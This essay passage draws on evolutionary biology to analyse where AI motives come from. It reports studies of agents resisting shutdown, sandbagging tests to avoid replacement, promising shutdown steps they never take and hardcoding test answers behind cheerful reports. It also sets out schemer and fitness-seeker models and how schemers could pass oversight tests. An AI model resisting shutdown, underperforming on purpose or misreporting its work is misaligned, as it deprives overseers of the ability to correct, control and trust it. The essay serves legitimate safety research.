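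People may also hand over part of the breeder's job to AIs. If an AI led most of a company's research but people decided which models to release, people would still control reproduction in Boudry and Friederich's sense. But if they based those decisions on another AI's ratings, that AI's judgment would help determine which models survived.

Boudry and Friederich are right that selection won't be blind if AIs eventually choose their own successors. But dogs became gentle because the people breeding them wanted gentle dogs, and the traits of an AI's successors would likewise depend on what that AI favors.

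## Built-in drives and goals worked out from other goals

When an agent resists shutdown, its developers need to know why. If it only wants the job done, they can end the resistance by giving the job to another agent. If staying on is a terminal drive, they have to change the agent itself.

### Why animals have drives

Squirrels have an urge to bury nuts because their ancestors couldn't plan for winter. Even a much cleverer animal would struggle to act on an instruction to spread its genes, since it would have to work out how today's choices affect grandchildren years from now. Natural selection also can't prepare an animal for particular events, because it preserves what worked for ancestors who never faced those events. But genes can give an animal a way to judge situations as they arise, as hunger does even with foods that its ancestors never tasted.

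Heylighen calls these internal checks "vicarious selectors", a term he takes from the evolutionary theorist Donald Campbell. An animal that spits out a bitter berry rejects an action that might have killed it, so taste substitutes for natural selection before the harm is done. Bacteria do something similar without a brain when they sense food getting scarcer and change direction. Selectors that evolved later let an animal anticipate harm earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can imagine the pain avoids the bush.

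Drives also make learning faster, because an animal can learn from hundreds of meals but not from its own death. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) cites research on evolved reward functions, which often reward the means as well as the end because this speeds up learning. Biologists use this to explain why desires for food and play seem to be hardwired, although both affect reproduction only indirectly.

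### How a planner derives a goal

An agent that can plan might choose to stay on without having a built-in drive to do so. It can predict how its job will go if it continues or stops, and choose whichever is better for the job. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, the agent favors continuing if a plan that keeps it running serves its goal better, after counting all drawbacks, than a plan that doesn't. Continuing has no such advantage if the task is complete or another system will take over.

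Suppose the agent moving billing records learns that its server will shut down at five o'clock. Finishing the move is worth 100 points to it, and it has a 95% chance of finishing if it keeps running. Resisting shutdown would lose it time worth 5 points. The table uses these invented figures to show its net gain from resisting, first if it cares only about the records and then if it also values its own survival at 20 points.

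| Chance that a successor finishes the job | Gain from resisting, no terminal drive | Gain from resisting, with a drive worth 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 110 |
| 60% | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 0 | 20 |
| 95% | −5 | 15 |
| 99% | −9 | 11 |

An agent that wants to keep running only to get its job done has less reason to do so as its successor improves, and eventually it serves that goal better by stopping. An agent with a built-in drive to keep running resists even in the last row, where resisting makes the job less likely to succeed.

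What an agent will do depends on its other goals and how much they weigh, not just on usefulness, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also argues. If the billing agent also put 100 points on obeying its operators, it wouldn't resist in any row of the table.

### The successor test

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines the two kinds of agent mathematically. One maximizes the expected time for which it exists, and the other maximizes reward and survives because survival helps. The paper looks for differences inside the agent because the two can behave identically. That is true only while survival and reward go together, so a tester can separate them by convincing the agent that another system will finish the job equally well. The agent's wish to keep running should then disappear if it was derived from the goal of reward, but persist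 if it is a terminal drive.

For the test to work, the successor must share the agent's goal, and resisting should lose the agent few points. If resisting lost it 5 points, the test would miss a drive worth only 3 points to the agent.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest large experiment. A simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand over its work, and the researchers compare what the agent says with what it does with its tools. Across 15 models, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

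The researchers then changed one feature of the scenarios at a time. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, the share of episodes in which the agent resisted and cited the task fell from 12% to about 6%, while the share in which it resisted and cited its own fate didn't change. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while those citing the task stayed at 12%. An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, but it would be odd if invented reasons became less common only when the matching feature of the scenario changed.

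Concern for the task can be specific. A coding agent that was supposed to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Other results look more like a drive. Agents taking a short test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would get them replaced and their weights deleted, but in only 5% when it wouldn't. However, a model playing a character who fears deletion would do the same, so the successor test can't distinguish a terminal drive from a role learned from text.

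In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the same two sets of benchmark scores twice, telling each model once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement. In over 40% of scenarios, most models recommended keeping the current system when told they were that system, but recommended replacing it when told they were the replacement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%.

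The bias shrank as the replacement's advantage grew, and when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model. A weak survival drive could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of arguing for whichever side the prompt assigns. More reasoning also reduced the bias, from 77% to 33% between two versions of one Qwen model. This is weak evidence against the bias coming from a plan to survive, because a model that had worked out such a plan would have no obvious reason to drop it after reasoning longer.

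### Persistence and price

A terminal drive should appear in many kinds of situation, as hunger returns whatever a person is working on, while a derived goal should appear only where it helps achieve another goal. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In one job, the shortcut was to tamper with the controls that would shut down the agent's machine.

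Agents took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and three of the seven jobs accounted for 85% of the cases. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. Mentioning the agent's permanent termination had no comparable effect. This looks like means-end reasoning. However, most of the shortcuts involved money, computing quotas or permissions, so the experiment is a weak test for a survival drive in particular.

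Zhang and colleagues did find that agents prevented the intended outcome more often when they faced deletion (24% of episodes) than when they faced only restriction (12%). The two experiments measured different behaviors, one breaking a rule to finish a job and the other failing to carry out a decision about oneself.

Testers can also look at what an agent will give up. An agent with a derived wish to keep running should trade its remaining hours for anything that helps the job more, such as a faster machine for its successor. One with a terminal drive should sometimes accept a worse result in order to keep running. A single trade proves little, because people trade away terminal desires too, as when a parent skips dinner to feed a child. An agent that gives something up for running time its job doesn't need is stronger evidence of a terminal drive.

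Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, measured whether agents would give something up to influence when they shut down. They trained agents with a reward that penalizes repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, which teaches an agent to choose at random between short and long runs. In unfamiliar environments, these agents were significantly less likely to make that trade. So training can weaken agents' motive to control when they shut down, whatever the source of that motive.

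### The behavioral selection model

The tests show what a finished agent wants, but a forecaster would like to know in advance which motives training will produce. In December 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model for this purpose. It has four steps:

1. A trained network contains many "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. One might make a robot reach for trash whenever it sees some.
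2. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the network's actions, which researchers could in principle measure by removing it.
3. Training strengthens the patterns behind actions that earn reward.
4. A pattern therefore tends to gain influence if the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it.

Some patterns are motives. To predict how well a motive will do, a forecaster draws a chain of causes and effects. For a coding agent, the agent's actions affect how many tests its code passes and how a second network rates its work. These results determine the reward, the reward determines which patterns have influence in the released model, and that influence affects the world. A motive can aim at any point in this chain.

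Suppose an agent gets one point for each of ten tests its code passes and up to five for its report to the user. One test is faulty and requires a result that contradicts the user's instructions. Correct code passes the other nine, and an honest report about the failure gets three points. The agent can pass the tenth test by writing the expected answer directly into the code, and a cheerful report that hides this gets five points.

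| What the agent wants | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| To do what the user asked | Writes correct code and an honest report | 12 |
| A high reward | Cheats on the faulty test and hides it | 15 |
| Power in the distant future, for which it must first reach release | Cheats on the faulty test and hides it | 15 |
| Passing tests in coding jobs and praise for its reports | Cheats on the faulty test and hides it | 15 |

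If training compares each of these four attempts with their average of 14.25, it discourages the honest attempt with a strength of 2.25 and reinforces each of the others with a strength of 0.75. Training can't distinguish between the three cheating agents because they did the same thing.

Mallen and Shlegeris call these three types fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something else closely tied to gaining influence, for its own sake. A schemer wants some later consequence of having influence, and seeks reward only as a means to it. A kludge has a mixture of narrow motives that together score well in training. The kludge is the most like an animal, with many separate drives that each worked in the surroundings where they formed. The schemer is the planner, since it derives its wish for reward from another goal.

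The three agents could behave very differently after release, in a job with no tests or ratings. The schemer could start gathering power. The fitness-seeker might behave as if someone were still scoring it, while the kludge might keep writing cheerful reports and do nothing worse. Developers can test for some of these differences by credibly offering a high reward for something harmful. An agent that wants only reward should accept, but a competent schemer should refuse because accepting might prevent its release. Developers who reject every agent that accepts could therefore end up favoring schemers.

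Selection alone doesn't determine which of the three types will appear, so the model also needs what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, which are everything else that makes a motive more or less likely. Pretraining may make the intended motive easy to learn, because the text describes it. A single general motive may take fewer weights than dozens of narrow ones, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers. Narrow habits take less reasoning, which favors kludges. A huge number of distant goals would all lead to scheming, but this favors schemers only if training is at all likely to produce such goals. Training also can't reinforce the cheat that would have scored best if the agent never tries it.

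Any actual forecast depends mostly on the priors, which nobody has measured well. The model is more useful for showing that a high score is compatible with very different motives, and for working out which experiments would distinguish between them.

Mallen later clarified that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on AI motives. An agent that valued honesty but noticed it was cheating on tests might resolve the conflict either way, and its past rewards alone might not be enough to predict which. He also expects that, after release, AIs will influence one another's motives through shared memory and communication, much as culture shapes what people want.

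### How a means becomes an end

An agent could at first save copies of itself because it has worked out that this helps with its job, and later save them whether or not it helps. Training could cause this change in at least two ways.

The simpler way is for the reward to include the means. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small mistake of this kind can be disastrous, using an example with three situations. In the ordinary situation, the agent earns nothing and waits a long time for an opportunity. It then passes through the means, where it loses 1 point, and reaches the end, where it gains many points, before returning to the ordinary situation.

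If the wait averages 100 steps and the end is worth 20 points, a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designers' reward function mistakenly gives the agent 1 point for being at the means instead of taking one away. Under that function, a full cycle earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means earns 1 point per step. An agent that stays there never reaches the end, and by the designers' real standard it loses a point at every step.

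This has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level ended the game, but the agent could keep collecting points on the ladder.

Human raters can easily cause the mistake. Someone comparing two unfinished attempts tends to prefer the one that looks likely to succeed. If raters prefer attempts in which the agent has saved a backup, a network that learns from their choices may treat backups as good in themselves. Marklund and colleagues describe a perverse version in which the human wants the agent to shut down and rewards it for steps toward shutting down. The agent then has a reason to stay on so it can keep taking those steps.

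A means can also become an end when the reward is correct. If saving a copy helps in every training job, an agent that does so automatically scores as well as one that first works out whether a copy would help, and it uses less computation. The reasoning that linked the copy to the job may gradually disappear because it is never needed in training. Animals have drives for a related reason, since a fixed urge takes less effort than a calculation whose answer is nearly always the same.

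The remedy is to vary the training jobs. Suppose working out whether a copy would help lowers an agent's score by 0.01 points, and saving an unnecessary copy lowers it by 0.1. If copies are unnecessary in 30% of jobs, an agent that always saves one loses an average of 0.03 points per job, while an agent that checks first loses 0.01, so training favors checking. If copies are unnecessary in only 5% of jobs, the agent that always saves loses 0.005 and does better. Adding a few jobs with a reliable successor, where no copy is needed, may therefore not be enough to make training favor checking.

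Designers can also avoid rewarding the means directly, though an agent learns more slowly if it gets nothing until it succeeds. In 1999, the AI researcher Andrew Ng and colleagues published a compromise that rewards progress and deducts the same amount for moving back. In another experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination and learned to ride in circles. Under Ng's method, a full circle would earn nothing, and neither would waiting on a ladder. This removes the incentive to repeat or prolong the means without reaching the goal, but it doesn't prevent a useful habit from becoming automatic.

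### Boudry's two senses of "goal"

Some critics think this discussion misuses the word "goal". In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry grants that a chess program has the goal of checkmate in a loose sense, which helps people predict its moves. But that goal covers only one game, or even one move, while an organism's goals persist across situations, and survival underlies nearly all of them. A chess program that is about to win doesn't resist being unplugged, even though that would prevent it from reaching checkmate. Boudry says language models are also completely indifferent to interruption.

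The best reply is that a system can derive a wish to survive from a short-term goal. It needs a goal that lasts until, say, five o'clock, knowledge that its server will stop before then, and some way to act on that knowledge. A chess program has no information about being shut down. An agent with such a goal that can read notices and run commands on its own server meets all three conditions, in either sense of "goal".

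Experiments also contradict the claim of complete indifference. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. The hundreds of agents that joined an intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems during an OpenAI evaluation clearly had aims beyond the task their developers had set.

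Boudry could answer that resistance confined to an unfinished task is still very different from an animal's will to live. That seems right, and the results on successors and blocked procedures partly support him. As a remedy, he also proposes giving AIs goals that apply only while they are running and setting the reward to zero for any resistance to shutdown.

An agent told to process as many claims as it can while it runs will process more if it runs longer, so it has more reason to keep running than an agent told only to handle the current claim well. The penalty works only when someone detects the resistance, and Zhang and colleagues found that in 35% of cases of self-preservation the agent promised to take the required step but never did. The low rates they found for some models suggest that developers can greatly reduce the problem, but no episode lasted more than 20 turns, and an agent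 that works for days has more unfinished work to protect.

### Values and self-maintenance

Heylighen's objection is more basic. He thinks language models lack the constant work of staying alive, which is what makes anything matter to an organism. Technicians keep a language model's computers running, and if the power fails, the model does nothing about it. He calls such systems "allotelic", meaning their goals come from others.

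However, an agent can do means-end reasoning with a goal that someone else gave it. The billing agent has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it cares about the records only because the company told it to move them. Terminal drives don't obviously need a metabolism either. Heylighen says that drives are stand-ins for a selection process, and he describes reinforcement learning as one such process. If training consistently rewarded agents for staying on, it could therefore give them a drive to stay on. He replies, in effect, that developers select AIs for usefulness. This is largely true, but staying on is sometimes useful.

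Heylighen also argues against derived goals on the grounds that no agent could list everything that might interfere with a goal in the real world and plan against it all. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. Language models avoid this problem by choosing steps that seem plausible in context. Heylighen thinks that their standard of plausibility includes human ethics, so a model asked to maximize paperclip production wouldn't propose making paperclips out of people.

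This is a good argument against expecting an agent to try to eliminate every conceivable obstacle, but it is much weaker when the agent has just read a notice that one particular obstacle is due at five o'clock. It fits the results of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues only partly. Agents usually followed the rules, as they would if learned norms filtered their plans, but they broke them much more often when breaking them was the only way to finish the task.

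On Heylighen's account, survival drives would be more likely in agents that had to earn money to rent their own servers. Such agents would depend on a constant flow of resources, as animals depend on food. If developers then kept and copied the agents that stayed solvent, they would be selecting for self-maintenance, whatever job they had built the agents to do.

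## Just-so stories about evolution and about AI

Biologists use the term "just-so story", after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, for a plausible account of why a trait is useful that comes without a test that could show it false. If Heylighen is right, agents that have to pay for their own servers may come to protect themselves. But the opposite is about as easy to explain, since an agent that spent nothing on protecting itself could charge less, win more work and leave more copies.

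### Gould and Lewontin's complaint

Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow biologists of telling just-so stories. Both men regarded selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, and Lewontin had set out the three conditions for natural selection. They objected to the habit of splitting an organism into traits and assuming that selection had shaped each one for some purpose. When a trait looked badly designed, biologists called it the best available compromise with the other traits, so they counted even flaws as good design. The title refers to Voltaire's Dr. Pangloss, who believed that noses exist to carry spectacles.

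Splitting an organism into traits can go wrong at the start. The human chin, for example, results from the interaction of two growing regions of the jaw, though it looks like a separate part. Biologists who treated it as a separate part reached the opposite conclusion about its origin from the one most biologists favored by 1979.

Gould and Lewontin complained most about what happens when a story fails. The biologist David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates. Later they attacked the dummy less and their mates hardly at all. Barash reasoned that a male gains by driving off a possibly unfaithful mate before she lays, but not after.

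The males might also have lost interest because they recognized the dummy from earlier trials. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid. When Morton and colleagues tried a similar experiment on a related species, the males never attacked their mates. Morton and colleagues suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, and presented both results as consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked, "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study?"

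### By-products

St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice has a dome that rests on rounded arches. Where the arches meet below the dome, they leave four tapering triangular spaces, which Gould and Lewontin call spandrels. Any dome built on rounded arches leaves these spaces, and the artists made use of them. Each contains a mosaic of an evangelist and, in the narrow part below him, a man pouring water from a biblical river. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

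Some traits of living things are also by-products of changes in other traits. Gould and Lewontin thought the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, whose ancestors had longer ones, had probably shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs. The legs might still have helped it stand up, as a sign beside a model in Boston suggested. Lande's equation allows for such side effects. He calculated from breeding experiments on mice that selecting for body size alone also enlarges the brain, by about 3% for every 10% increase in body weight.

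A trait's usefulness is therefore weak evidence of why the trait exists, though selection may still explain some traits. Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, describes the paper as an attack on the idea that selection accounts for everything about an organism's form.

### How long dung flies mate

Many biologists answered that an explanation based on usefulness can be tested if it predicts a number. Geoff Parker tested one this way with the yellow dung fly. Females come to fresh cattle dung to lay eggs, usually carrying sperm from earlier matings. The longer a male mates, the more of that sperm he displaces and the more eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. He also needs time to find each female and guard her while she lays.

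In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, Parker recalls how he measured the gain from longer matings. He irradiated some males so that their sperm could still fertilize eggs, but the eggs wouldn't hatch. He could then tell from the unhatched eggs how many each male had fertilized.

If selection has favored males that fertilize the most eggs per minute, the best mating time t is the one that maximizes

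g(t) / (t + T)

where g(t) is the share of a female's eggs that the male fertilizes, and T is the time he spends searching and guarding. With invented figures and a T of 150 minutes, a mating of about 40 minutes beats a shorter or a longer one:

| Mating time | Eggs fertilized | Total time per female | Eggs per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 70% | 170 minutes | 0.41% |
| 40 minutes | 91% | 190 minutes | 0.48% |
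| 60 minutes | 97% | 210 minutes | 0.46% |

Given real measurements, the model predicted that the flies would mate for 42 minutes. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) reports that they actually mated for about 36. Biologists already knew this figure, so the model wasn't forecasting something unknown. But its prediction was calculated from other measurements and could have been far off, such as five minutes or three hours.

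A later version of the model made one wrong prediction, that very small males would mate for much longer than they do. It assumed that a male puts his sperm directly into the female's storage organs. Experiments with radioactive labels and examination of the females' tissues showed that he leaves it in another chamber and she moves it into storage. A new model that included this step predicted mating times close to those observed for males of every size.

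When their first story failed, the bluebird researchers replaced it with a guess that females were scarce. The new assumption about the flies also replaced one that had failed, but separate experiments supported it. Even so, the good fit doesn't prove that the flies' behavior is optimal. Defenders of such models say the models test how well biologists understand the limits within which an animal evolved.

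### "AIs will seek status because status is useful"

Forecasts about AI often resemble the bluebird story more than the dung-fly model. For example, the claim that AIs will seek status because status is useful needs at least four further claims to work as an argument from selection.

A just-so story about AI seeking status assumes that status-seeking is a single trait. In people, it includes wanting admiration, resenting rivals and wanting a say in the group's decisions. An AI could have one of these without the others. A model might also learn to sound confident because human raters like confident answers, and people might then mistake its tone for ambition.

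A trait also has to arise before selection can favor it, and even then a useful mutation usually disappears by chance. Gould and Lewontin give its probability of spreading as twice its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage spreads only 2% of the time. Rare behavior in AI training faces a similar obstacle. If an agent would try to raise its rank in one of every million attempts at its task, and training consists of 100,000 attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that it will ever try. Language models probably try more often because their training text contains so much about ambitious people, but in that case the text is part of the explanation for the behavior.

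Training also has to reward the trait. Status helps people because they live among others who remember them. A coding agent that works alone and is scored by a test program gets no reward for status. An agent in a team might gain from a good reputation, but only if the reputation lasts from one job to the next and affects its reward. If status becomes useful only after release, that usefulness can't have shaped the agent's weights during training, though the agent might still work out through means-end reasoning that status would help it.

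Finally, there must be no easier way to get the same benefit. An agent that needs help from other agents could show them its test results, or its developers could give it authority to assign work. Evolution often produces several solutions to one problem. Gould and Lewontin describe West Indian land snails that almost always develop white, thick, squat shells on windy, rocky coasts. The shells can become white in at least two ways, thick in two and squat in three, and all 12 combinations occur in the Bahamas.

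A forecaster who gives each of the four claims a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that all four are true at about 24%. Even if the argument fails, AIs could still seek status for another reason, such as imitating human characters.

The forecast also needs a result that would count against it. If agents showed no interest in status, a defender could say that they were hiding their ambition because open ambition is unpopular. To imitate Parker, a forecaster would measure how much reward an agent gains from a higher rank and how much work it takes to get there. The forecaster would then predict how much effort a trained agent will put into raising its rank, and that prediction could be wrong.

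### "AIs will be docile because we select for docility"

Optimists about AI can make the same mistake when they claim that AIs will be docile because people select for docility. This claim has better support than the one about status, because a pretrained model can already play obedient characters and developers try to reward docility.

It isn't certain what selection pressures on AI models actually reward. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) distinguishes a test's stated pass criterion from its intended purpose. Selection can favor a model that meets the criterion without serving the purpose.

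Docility in an AI may also be several traits, including being polite, following instructions, accepting correction and letting people switch it off. Training has many chances to strengthen the first two because they matter in almost every conversation. If shutdown rarely comes up, training could leave a model polite and obedient but still inclined to resist being switched off.

An easier solution might earn the same score. For example, an agent could learn to give way in the situations its training covers without learning to accept human control in general. But a general habit of giving way might be simpler to learn than many narrow ones. Only experiments can settle which happens.

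Google presumably didn't want any of its models to resist decisions about their own future, but in the *SurvAIval* experiments one Gemini model resisted far more often than another. Knowing that a developer wants a docile model therefore isn't enough to predict that the model will be docile.

### Talking apes and scheming AIs

Researchers can also tell just-so stories about their own experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this has happened in research on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They compare the field with attempts to teach language to apes.

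In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird." Researchers collected impressive moments like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. In the 1970s, the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. In one 16-sign "sentence," Nim just asked for an orange over and over. Terrace proposed a simpler explanation: the apes had learned to keep signing until they got what they wanted.

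Summerfield and colleagues criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and a clear theory, and describing models too readily in mental terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle for it. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

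They also think that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look alarming. If researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut down, it may sometimes keep working. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better might waver in the same way, but nobody would see that as a threat to humanity. Researchers could test this by keeping the conflict between the instructions and changing the story.

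Researchers who run such experiments accept much of the criticism, but one of their two main replies is that the need for controls depends on the purpose. Controls are essential for estimating how likely a model is to misbehave, since it is easy to make a model do almost anything by asking. But one clear violation is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules. That is true, though one violation can't show how common the behavior is or what caused it.

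The other reply defends the use of mental language. Deceiving someone means trying to make them believe something you don't believe yourself, so the definition refers to beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose role reveals little about his own desires. The researchers reply that people mostly deal with one role, the Assistant, so that role's apparent desires matter for safety.

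Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models. They also accept that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI abilities are growing fast. Some later experiments have better controls. *SurvAIval*, for example, compared agents that would be replaced for scoring well on a test with agents that wouldn't. The first group gave wrong answers much more often, and random mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference.

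### Rerunning the history of a network

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work internally, wants researchers to pay more attention to how networks develop. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent," the form of gradient descent that works through training data in batches. She was adapting the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's famous remark about evolution.

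Her essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, criticizes methods that look only at a finished network. A version on her own site begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought the birds that raised cuckoo chicks were showing Christian hospitality. Once people considered how the cuckoo's behavior had evolved, they could see that it was tricking those birds.

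A network's training history can also show that a feature has no current use. Audible's description of the interview *Training Is Nothing Like Learning with Naomi Saphra (Harvard)* summarizes Saphra's view that many structures inside trained networks mattered early in training but are meaningless by the end. Inventing a purpose for such a structure would be telling a just-so story, like the one on the sign beside the *Tyrannosaurus*.

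Paleontologists have only the remains that survived, but AI researchers can save a network's weights throughout training and see when a behavior first appears. If an agent began competing for rank before rank affected its reward, then rewards for rank didn't create the habit. The research group Timaeus studies how networks change during training, an approach that The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* calls "developmental interpretability."

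AI researchers can also repeat the training without the supposed pressure. Biologists can run this kind of experiment only on living species, preferably ones that breed quickly. *Thirty Years of the Biology of Spermatozoa* (Simmons, 2026) describes an experiment in which some populations of yellow dung flies evolved with competition between males' sperm and others evolved under enforced monogamy, which removed it. After ten generations, males from the populations with competition had larger testes. This is much better evidence that competition affects testis size than a story about why large testes would be useful.

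A similar experiment could test the forecast about status. Researchers would train ten teams of agents in which high-ranking members get the best-paid jobs, and ten in which a random draw assigns the jobs. If agents competed for rank in nine of the first ten teams and one of the second, the reward would be the likely cause. If they did so in nine of each, the researchers would need another explanation, probably the text. The draw would have to assign the jobs from the start of this training, because an agent might keep an old habit after it was no longer rewarded.

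Few organizations could afford to retrain a leading model this many times, so researchers would probably use smaller models, which may behave differently.

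## How to tell a convergent trait from a historical accident

Biologists have argued for decades about which traits would evolve again if the history of life were rerun. A trait is convergent if separate optimization processes reach it independently because solving the problem requires it. Contingent traits depend on accidents of one history and may not recur, so the evolution of a contingent trait in humans gives little reason to expect it in an AI.

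### Replaying the tape of life

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding life's history like a tape and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve even in a million replays, because small early accidents would change the course of evolution.

The paleontologist Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He thinks evolution can take many routes but reach few outcomes, because physics and chemistry allow only so many solutions to a problem. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence* describes how he compares evolution to a drop of water that takes the easiest path downhill and always reaches the ocean. He has collected a long list of solutions that evolved more than once. One example in *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* is the rotating motor that many microbes use to swim, which evolved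 separately in bacteria and in archaea, another group of single-celled organisms.

In NESCent's *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, the philosopher Russell Powell objects that defenders of convergence use such lists without separating repetitions that have different kinds of causes. Two closely related species may evolve the same trait because they inherited the same genes and way of growing. Such a repetition is weaker evidence that the problem requires the trait than one in distantly related species that share little of this machinery. It may even support Gould's view, since the shared machinery could be an accident. Biologists often call the first kind of repetition parallelism and the second convergence, although *Convergence and Parallelism in Evolution* argues that attempts to draw a sharp line between them fail.

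Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, add that lists of convergent traits leave out the cases where convergence could have happened but didn't. Saber teeth evolved at least five times, but nobody knows how many other predators faced the same conditions and never evolved them. One could also list many animals with no counterpart elsewhere, such as elephants, chameleons, platypuses and humans.

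### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of every population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later revive.

Much of what followed was repeatable. Blount and colleagues report that all twelve populations evolved faster growth and larger cells. Mutations also built up in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same point in the DNA.

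The ability to feed on citrate was the main exception. The liquid contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved this ability after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers rose several-fold. According to Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, none of the other eleven had evolved it after 70,000 generations.

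This population might have gained the ability by chance, through an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the populations at any time. Or the ability might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. To find out, the researchers revived cells from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) quotes results showing no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. An earlier mutation had evidently made the ability easier to evolve.

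All twelve populations had access to citrate from the first day, but eleven did not evolve the ability to grow on it. A trait can therefore be very useful and still fail to evolve in most of the populations that would benefit from it.

### Tests for convergence

To judge whether a trait is convergent, how many times it arose independently matters more than how common it is. Sharks and dolphins, for example, reached their similar shapes from very different ancestors. Agreement among ten language models is weak evidence of convergence if they all learned from the same text.

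A forecaster should also be able to explain what the trait is needed for without mentioning humans. For example, anything that moves fast through water has to limit drag, which explains the shape of sharks and dolphins and applies equally to submarines. The evidence is strongest when someone works out the requirement before seeing how it is met. In 1927 the biologist Nikolai Koltsov concluded that heredity must depend on giant double-stranded molecules, with each strand serving as a template for a new one. Biologists didn't discover the structure of DNA until 1953. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) takes successful predictions like this as a strong hint that some features of life are universal. The claim that people need friends, however, can't support a prediction about a coding agent until someone explains what friends do for people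 and why the agent would need that done.

Even a clear demand doesn't predict a particular trait if many traits would meet it. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes, a kind of lemur, both eat grubs that live inside wood. The woodpecker hammers with its beak and pulls the grubs out with a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with chisel-like teeth and uses a long, flexible finger. Similarly, an agent that could lose its work in a server crash might copy itself to another machine, but it might also save its notes or work faster.

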